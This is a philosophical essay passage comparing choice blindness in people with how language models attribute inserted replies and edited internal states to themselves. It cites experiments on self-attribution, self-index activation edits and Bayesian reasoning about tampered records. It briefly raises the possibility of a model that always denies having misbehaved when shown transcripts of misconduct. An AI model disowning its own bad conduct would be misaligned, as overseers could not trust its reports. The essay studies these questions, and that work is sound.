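Suppose a participant in the political study disagrees with a proposal for the state to take over Swedish schools from local authorities, and marks 20 out of 100. The tablet moves her mark to 75. She reads it out, says she agrees, and explains that a child's education shouldn't depend on how rich the town is. A week later, she marks 70 on a fresh sheet of paper. The example is invented, but participants in the study did change their answers in this way. Whether "agree" has become her answer depends on what makes a choice someone's own.

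She marked 20 and the software changed it to 75, so the answer on the tablet is not the one she gave. Nothing she thinks or says later can change that.

She isn't bound by the answer either. A person is bound by an answer if others may fairly hold her to it, for example by listing her as a supporter of the reform. People can be bound by things they didn't do themselves, as when a lawyer signs a contract for a client, but only if they authorized the act. This participant never authorized the tablet to answer for her. She accepted the answer later, but only because the experimenter had misled her about where it came from.

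Still, she endorses the answer now, because she has looked at the proposal again and agreed with it. The philosophers Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin give a reason to take this endorsement seriously. They argue that when people interpret themselves, they both describe what they are like and shape it. Someone who calls herself a vegetarian has a reason to turn down the next steak, and in time the description becomes true partly because she gave it. Similarly, the participant who says she supports state schools may begin to think and act like a supporter.

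The view that people construct their preferences strengthens this argument. If she also put together her original 20 on the spot, there is no special reason to treat it as what she really thinks. Her argument about rich and poor towns is a good one, and she came up with it herself. In an interview with PsyPost for *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (2018), Strandberg described choice blindness as a way to let people unleash "their own powers of argumentation".

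The main objection is that she came to this view through deception. She may support the reform partly because of her argument and partly because she falsely believes she has always supported it. One way to separate the two would be to tell her what the tablet did. If she still supports the reform, her view is based on her own reasons, and the trick matters no more than if she had found them in a book she picked up by mistake. If she goes back to 20, her endorsement depended on the false belief. Strandberg and colleagues explained the trick after the final ratings and collected no more, so nobody knows how many participants would have kept their new opinions.

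Even if she kept the view, it would be hers only from the time she came to hold it. She could truthfully say "I agree with the reform" but not "I agreed when I filled in the survey". Her endorsement is a new act, which she can own without owning the answer that led to it. The same distinction applies to a language model that defends an inserted reply in favour of blockbuster games. It wrote the defence but not the reply, so a later claim to have defended blockbusters would be true.

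## Whether self-attribution follows the record or the deed

The experiments with swaps and insertions suggest a simple argument about self-knowledge:

1. A swap or an insertion makes the record of a choice differ from the deed.
2. People and models then claim what the record shows.
3. They would not do so if their claims answered to the deed.
4. Therefore self-attribution follows the record and not the deed.

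The experiments leave little doubt about the weak version of the conclusion, that the record influences what people and models say about themselves. The strong version, that only the record influences what they say, requires the premises to hold for all four kinds of claim: "I did it", "I meant it", "I did it because" and "I stand by it".

### Whether there is a deed to depart from

For people, swapping the photographs does separate the record from the deed, because the participant pointed at one photograph and is holding the other. The reasons she gives are harder to judge, because nobody knows what made her prefer the first face.

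For models, the first premise often fails because an inserted reply usually contradicts a disposition, such as a stable preference for indie games, rather than a choice the model made. A model might know its dispositions without remembering any particular act. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, although the ability does not carry over easily from one model or task to another. Such a model could correctly disown the inserted argument because it knows what it would have said, even if it doesn't remember what it did say. A woman who knows that she never likes blondes could likewise be right to reject a photograph without remembering which one she pointed to.

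Editing an answer that a model gave also changes the internal trace of that answer. To find out whether the model relies on the text or the trace, researchers have to change its internal states and leave the text alone.

### Which claims follow a false record

The claim "I did it" follows the record more closely than the deed, even when the record is false. Participants did not object to roughly three quarters of the swapped faces, and Claude Opus 4.5 attributed to itself about 91% of the whole replies that Wang and colleagues had inserted against its preference.

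Other claims follow the record less closely. In *Aligning to Illusions*, people gave reasons for a swapped choice, and most of the reasons that fitted only one response fitted the one they had actually chosen. Many speakers who heard themselves say "grey" accepted that they had said it but called it a slip. Claude Opus 4.5 stood by the inserted preference in about two thirds of cases, but claimed the reply as its own much more often. The models Lindsey tested usually disowned a forced word such as "bread" when he asked whether they had meant it.

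People and models both seem more likely to claim a false record as their own when it fits the situation. "Grey" is a likely mistake in a test with the word "grey" on the screen, and a chatbot might well write a paragraph praising blockbuster games, but "bread" is a strange reply to a sentence about a painting. The effect of plausibility suggests that people and models use other information to judge the record.

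Some philosophers doubt that people are mistaken about their choice. On their reading, a participant who defends the swapped photograph has changed her mind. Dominic Lopes suggested in 2014 that she comes to prefer the face because she believes she chose it. If so, "I like her better" is true when she says it, but she does not know that her preference has changed.

This reading works for claims in the present tense, but it cannot make "I chose her because she had dark hair" true of a participant who pointed at a blonde. It also requires the participant's preference to have changed, but many participants who missed a swap still picked their original face when they chose again.

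### Editing the mark of authorship

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models 150 short, neutral descriptions and asked who had written each one. Each description appeared under three labels: as the assistant's message, as the user's, and as a system message. Changing the label changed what the models claimed to have written, even though the wording stayed the same.

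Li and colleagues tested 25 open models. In 13 of them, the internal states for a message labelled as the assistant's were distinct from those for the same message under the other two labels, a difference the researchers call a self-index. Seven of the 13 models also recognized the assistant's messages, meaning that they answered "you" clearly more often about them than about the others. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for messages with the assistant's label and at most 0.07 for the rest. None of the 12 models without a self-index recognized the assistant's messages.

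The researchers then exchanged a small part of the internal state. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant's and the user's version of a text differed most. Let *x* be the state of the assistant's version, *y* the state of the user's version at the same position, and *B* a matrix whose columns are the eight directions. The edited state is

*x* + (*yB* − *xB*)*B*ᵀ.

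It has the values of *y* along those eight directions and the values of *x* along all others.

They made this edit in six models, running one both with and without reasoning. In all seven set-ups, the models almost stopped claiming the message, with the rate of "you" falling to 0.07 or less. The reverse edit made them claim messages with the user's label, but its effect ranged from 9% to 126% of the normal gap between the two labels. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, with at least 93% of answers correct, so the edits had not simply confused them.

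The edits also changed what models did. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer would think of a secret number. A model should invite the other player to guess if it took the message as its own, and should guess if it took the message as the user's. The researchers did not ask the models who had written the message. Five of the set-ups played the game well enough to test, and whenever an edit changed the role a model took, the change was in the direction the researchers had predicted.

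The experiment provides limited evidence about deeds because the researchers supplied all 150 texts. A model that "recognized its own message" was claiming text it had never written. The self-index tracks the label on a message, which is part of the record, so the edit changed the model's internal copy of the recorded authorship. The model's answers to the questions about numbers show that it could still read the message, but not that it could still read the label.

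The label is also not always enough to make a model claim a message. The software that formats conversations for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. When the researchers left the block out and the model answered without reasoning, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When it reasoned first, it still claimed 63% of the messages.

### What each change does to the claim

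An experiment can leave both the record and the trace of a choice unchanged and only tell the subject something about it. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models a counterargument to one of their answers, sometimes adding that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session. With that addition, every model changed its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The increase was tiny in some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B (0.5 points).

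The table sorts the main cases by what the experimenters changed.

| Changed | Case | Claim | What the claim followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A person receives the photograph she rejected | "I did it" | The record, in most trials |
| Record | A speaker says "green" and hears "grey" | "I did it" | The record, in about half of the trials analysed |
| Record | The same speaker | "I meant it" | Often the task, since she calls "grey" a slip |
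| Record | Claude Opus 4.5 reads an inserted reply | "I did it" | The record, in about 91% of trials |
| Record | The same model | "I stand by it" | The record, in about two thirds of trials |
| Trace | A student hears "swan" just before someone else stops the cursor on a swan | "I meant it" | Partly the planted thought |
| Trace | Lindsey injects "bread" before the forced word | "I meant it" | The planted concept, in some trials |
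| Trace | G. and Lindsey replace the stored request | "I did it" | The replacement |
| Trace | Li and colleagues exchange the self-index | "I did it" | The exchanged self-index |
| Only what someone says | A user tells a model that it chose the other response | "I did it" | The true record almost always in nine models; the user's statement in 4% to 33% of trials in six |
| Only what someone says | A prompt credits the model with a counterargument | "I stand by it" | Slightly more often the counterargument |

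The cases in which only the trace changed refute the strong conclusion for models. The claim changed even though the text stayed the same, so the claim cannot depend on the text alone. The "bread" experiment is the best evidence for this. A defender of the strong conclusion can explain the other two cases more easily, because replacing the stored request or the self-index also changes the model's internal version of the record.

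The same cases also show that models don't have direct knowledge of what they did. If they did, planting the concept would not make a model accept "bread" as its own word. The trace is fallible evidence, and a false trace misleads a model much as a false record does.

People are harder to test in this way because experimenters can't directly edit a participant's memory. The toy swan experiment comes closest, and in it the planted thought had only a modest effect on participants' reports that they had meant the action.

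### When it is reasonable to accept a swap

A participant who remembers choosing one face but is holding a photograph of another has to explain the mismatch. Somebody may have tampered with the photographs, or she may have misremembered, misread the picture or pointed at the wrong one. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should assign to tampering. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

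Suppose that people tamper with such records once in 1,000 times, and that a mismatch is 100 times likelier when somebody has tampered than when nobody has. The odds of tampering after a mismatch are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

(1/999) × 100 ≈ 0.10,

which corresponds to a probability of about 9%. It may be easier to see by counting. Say that tampering always produces a mismatch and that ordinary error produces one in every 100 untouched records. Out of 100,000 records, 100 have been altered and give 100 mismatches. The other 99,900 give 999. Only 100 of the 1,099 mismatches come from tampering.

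If people instead tampered with one record in five, the odds of tampering after a mismatch would be (0.2/0.8) × 100 = 25, or a probability of about 96%. Two people with the same memory and the same card should therefore reach different conclusions if one thinks tampering is rare and blames herself, while the other thinks it is common and accuses the experimenter. With a likelihood ratio of 100, tampering becomes the likelier explanation once it affects about one record in 100.

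Several findings fit this pattern. Most participants who noticed something wrong with their survey answers blamed themselves, and participants in Grassi and colleagues' study objected more often as the swaps went on. A warning about inserted text made Claude Opus 4.5 quicker to disown insertions, but also made it abandon more of its genuine replies. Raising the prior probability of tampering should have both effects, whereas better memory or closer attention should only make the model quicker to disown insertions.

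The calculation is only a partial excuse. It applies if a participant compares the card with her memory and notices a mismatch. Even then, she should become less sure, because a 9% chance of tampering is about 90 times higher than the chance she started with, and the other explanations of a mismatch mostly involve some error of her own. Yet Johansson and colleagues found no extra hesitation in the reasons people gave after a swap. At most, the calculation justifies her in saying "I suppose I picked this one", without adding that she picked it because she loves dark hair.

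### Following the record and answering to the deed

The Bayesian example explains why a participant's claims follow the record, but it also suggests that the deed still determines whether they are true. She treats the card as evidence of what she did. Similarly, a historian who relies on a forged letter makes false claims about a king, but they are still claims about the king, and she will withdraw them when she learns of the forgery. Participants who reacted with surprise or disbelief when the experimenter revealed the trick could likewise see that they had been wrong about what they did.

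The premise would be more plausible if it said that people with direct knowledge of the deed would never accept a false record. But even this is doubtful, because someone can have a memory and give it too little weight. In the illustration, with the same prior, the probability of tampering would rise from 9% to 91% if the memory were clear enough to make a mismatch 10,000 times more likely with tampering than without it. People usually side with the card, which suggests that they remember the choice weakly or trust the memory too little, but doesn't show that memory plays no part.

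The answer varies between models. When Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason before it answered, it caught far more insertions, so its claim of authorship did respond to further evidence. If almost no evidence in the text can change a model's answer, as seems true of DeepSeek V3, the model is answering "me" out of habit rather than making a claim about what it did.

Whether someone is right to say "I stand by it" does not depend on what they did in the past. For example, nobody's earlier statements determine whether indie games are better than blockbusters. A person or a model can therefore adopt an inserted answer to that question without being wrong about the past. If they are at fault, it is for relying on an old answer instead of thinking about the question.

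### Knowing yourself as others know you

Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1967 and 1972, would lead us to expect choice blindness. It holds that people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing their behavior and its circumstances. When their internal cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in much the same position as an outside observer. A participant who has seen two strangers' faces for a few seconds has weak cues, and the card in her hand is strong evidence of which face she chose.

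Bem limits his theory to cases where people's internal cues are weak, so it does not support the strong conclusion. It implies that people with clear preferences should rely less on the record, and people do catch more reversals of their stronger opinions. But they missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had marked the end of the scale, which is hard for his theory to explain. A defender could reply that people can mark a 9 without holding a strong opinion.

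Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, goes much further and argues that people use a single faculty to understand both their own minds and those of others. On his account, this faculty has no direct access to beliefs, decisions or intentions. It can only interpret what reaches the senses, including mental images and inner speech, so people's advantage in knowing themselves is that only they can hear their own inner speech.

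Carruthers's main example comes from experiments in which students write an essay against their own opinion, such as one in favour of higher tuition fees. Some students believe they had little choice about writing it, and others believe they agreed freely. Both groups argue equally well, but only those who think they chose freely report a milder opinion afterwards. If the experimenter first asks these students how important the subject is, they say it matters little and then report their opinion unchanged. Carruthers takes this to show that they are picking whichever answer makes them feel better about the essay. If they were reporting a belief they already held, the order of the questions should not matter.

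Both groups produce the same kind of record, an essay they really wrote, but they report different attitudes. So people's self-reports depend on how they interpret the record as well as on what it contains. This fits *Who Flips?*, where the same argument influenced a model more when someone credited the model with it.

A philosopher who commented on Carruthers's essay raised a problem. Suppose I hear myself say inwardly that fees should not rise, and conclude that I believe it. The conclusion is justified only if I usually believe what I say to myself. But I could have learned that only by checking my inner speech against my beliefs, which seems to require some other way of knowing them. Carruthers's best reply is that the faculty uses a built-in rule that anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it, instead of reasoning from evidence in this way. He thinks the rule also explains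 why her own interpretations never feel like interpretations to her.

The edits to models' internal states are less of a problem for Carruthers than for the strong conclusion, because he does not claim that people rely only on outward records. A model that compares "bread" with a stored state may still be interpreting evidence, as he says people do, but using more evidence than the transcript contains.

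### Knowing yourself by acting and deciding

Other philosophers hold that people know some things about themselves because they are the ones acting or deciding. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), gave the example of a man who goes around town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list does not match what is in the basket, the detective has recorded something wrong, but if the man's own list does not match, the mistake is in what he did, and he has to correct the shopping.

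On Anscombe's view, an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing works like the man's list. It does not come from observation, and if her action doesn't match it, the mistake is in the action. The speakers who heard "grey" and called it a slip fit this view surprisingly well. They were wrong to think they had misspoken, since they had said "green", but they still knew what they had meant to say.

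Anscombe's view concerns a person's knowledge of what she is doing now. The participant who picks up the wrong card is answering a question about the past. She has stopped acting and must rely on memory like anyone else. Choice blindness is therefore compatible with her having known which face she was pointing at as she pointed. A critic can reply that such knowledge matters little if she loses it two seconds later.

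In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran applies a related idea to beliefs. A person asked whether she believes the state should monitor e-mail normally thinks about e-mail surveillance, not about herself. She makes up her mind by answering the question about surveillance, and "I believe it should" expresses a commitment for which she is responsible. Moran calls such a statement an avowal. A psychologist might predict her answer from her past behaviour, but if she did the same, she would be treating her own belief as if it were a stranger's.

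Moran's account is the most natural explanation of "I stand by it", and it fits the moral survey reasonably well. A participant who reads the reversed statement, thinks about it and argues for it has made up her mind, even if she reached a different view five minutes earlier. But the account also implies that she should be thinking about surveillance, not about what the form says she thinks. If the false rating tips her towards agreement, she is taking her view from a record. The experiments challenge Moran's account on this point, although they don't show how often this happens outside them.

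Models are under more pressure than people to stand by an answer attributed to them. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma kept a visible first answer much more often when the answer was labeled as Gemma's than when it was labeled as another model's. A model that considered only the question would have had no reason to treat the two cases differently.

### What confabulation shows about self-knowledge

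If some sincere explanations are inventions, people may have reason to doubt all of them. *A Problem for Self-Knowledge* (Scaife, 2014) raises the worry that people cannot tell by introspection when they are confabulating. Even if confabulation is rare and people usually have direct insight into their decisions, as one reply holds, they can never be sure that a particular explanation is not confabulated.

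Researchers disagree about whether confabulating feels different from introspecting. In *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, Fiala and Nichols (2009) argue against Carruthers that people who confabulate typically have low confidence in what they say, unlike people who seem to be introspecting. The choice blindness results are mixed. Raters found people no less certain when giving reasons after a swap. People in the Argentine political study were slightly less confident of altered answers, but the drop was far too small for anyone to use as a warning.

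In *Confabulation and Introspection*, Andreotta (2020) defends introspection of attitudes such as beliefs and intentions, arguing that neither the existence nor the pattern of confabulation rules it out. Choice blindness gives him some support, because people's errors in it are mostly about a past choice or its causes. Someone can be wrong about which face she chose, and why, and still know which of the two she likes now. Carruthers would answer that anyone who allows both interpretation and direct access has to explain when people use each, and that nobody has done so in a way that covers all the data.

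Another response is to change what self-knowledge is supposed to achieve. *Does confabulation pose a threat to first person authority* bases a person's authority over her own mind on her ability to make her actions and her statements about herself match, by adjusting either one. On this view, she keeps that authority if she confabulates occasionally but loses it if she systematically fails to make them match. A participant who accepts a false political answer as her own and then acts on it for years would therefore keep her authority. That makes sense if authority is about commitments, but she would still be wrong about what she marked on the survey.

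Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, draws the opposite of the usual lesson from confabulation. She starts from three observations. People who confabulate give reasons they supposedly acted on, not causes such as their upbringing. They do this even after the experimenter tells them that nobody will read their answers. They also seem to do it more about themselves than about others, although she admits that nobody has tested this directly.

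Keeling's explanation is that people feel obliged to know the reasons for their attitudes and want to have met that obligation. For example, someone who believes that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua but can't say why seems open to criticism. Keeling argues that if people feel this obligation so widely, they probably have it, and that this favours views like Moran's, on which people are responsible for their attitudes and do not merely observe them.

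Feeling an obligation is weak evidence of having one, since people can share a mistaken belief about what they owe each other. The proposal also explains only part of choice blindness. It explains why a participant who accepts the wrong photograph then gives reasons for choosing it, but not why she accepts it.

Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019) argues in *Confabulating Reasons* that people who confabulate are mainly offering arguments for their attitudes and only secondarily giving a psychological explanation of them. Her view supports the objection that people often hear "why?" as an invitation to defend the option in front of them. If she is right, claims such as "I picked this one" are better evidence about self-knowledge than the reasons that follow them.

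### Memory, bodies and transcripts

People have memories and bodily sensations of what they did that do not depend on the record. Saying a word always leaves different traces in a person than hearing someone else say it, even if the person fails to use them. A model has no equivalent, and a better memory would not give it one. A word that someone else typed into its context leaves the same internal states as an identical word that the model sampled, so even perfect introspection could not reveal who produced it.

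Models can reread the whole record, while a person cannot go back and watch herself point at a card. Some of the models' successes therefore reflect careful reading and have no counterpart in the card trick.

Li and colleagues compare the self-index to a signal that animals use to mark the effects of their own movements. A cricket's nervous system dampens its response to its own chirps, and people can't tickle themselves for a similar reason. But the animal's signal is a by-product of the command to move, so it occurs only when the animal has acted. The self-index, by contrast, appears whenever a message carries the assistant's label, even if the model never wrote the message.

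Training is another source of differences. According to Lindsey, developers train Claude models to resist users who attribute words to the assistant that it did not produce, and the models have become reasonably good at noticing text that is out of character. When a model disowns a reply, it may be relying on this training rather than checking what it did.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which the assistant had already begun to misbehave seriously. Claude Opus 4.5 said that 88% of them were not its own work. Those answers were correct, but it is hard to tell whether the model recognised that the transcripts were not its own, because the researchers had none in which it really had misbehaved in this way. A model that always denies bad behaviour would also have been correct. People also prefer to think that they did not do bad things, but an experimenter can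 check for this by including bad things they did.

Training may also determine whether a model has a self-index. Qwen3.8-27B has one, but the earlier Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which have the same architecture, do not. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the difference comes from training models to carry out long tasks, in which they must distinguish their own earlier steps from everything else in the context.

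### Whether similar behaviour means a similar mechanism

A person explaining a swapped photograph and a model explaining an inserted reply can sound alike, but this is weak evidence that the same process produces both explanations. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people giving reasons for what they did, so a model could reproduce the form of such explanations whatever goes on inside it. Even if Keeling is right that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation, a model may produce the same kind of sentence without that motive.

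People and language models could be similar at a more abstract level. Both may combine the record, a trace of the actual choice and an expectation about how often records are false, then go with whatever fits best. This would explain the influence of plausibility and warnings. But many systems weigh evidence in this sense, including spam filters, so we can infer little from the similarity about how people or models do it.

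Better evidence would come from changing the same factor for people and models and seeing whether they respond the same way. Preference strength is one such factor, and its effects differ. In the study by Grassi and colleagues, people with firmer preferences objected to more swaps. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its original answer more often when its preference was firmer, but it was no more likely to disown the inserted one.

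The comparison is imperfect because people could object whenever they liked, while the model had to answer "me" or "not me" to a direct question. An experiment that asked people the same forced question about each photograph, and separately let them choose again, would show whether confidence affects the two answers differently in people too.
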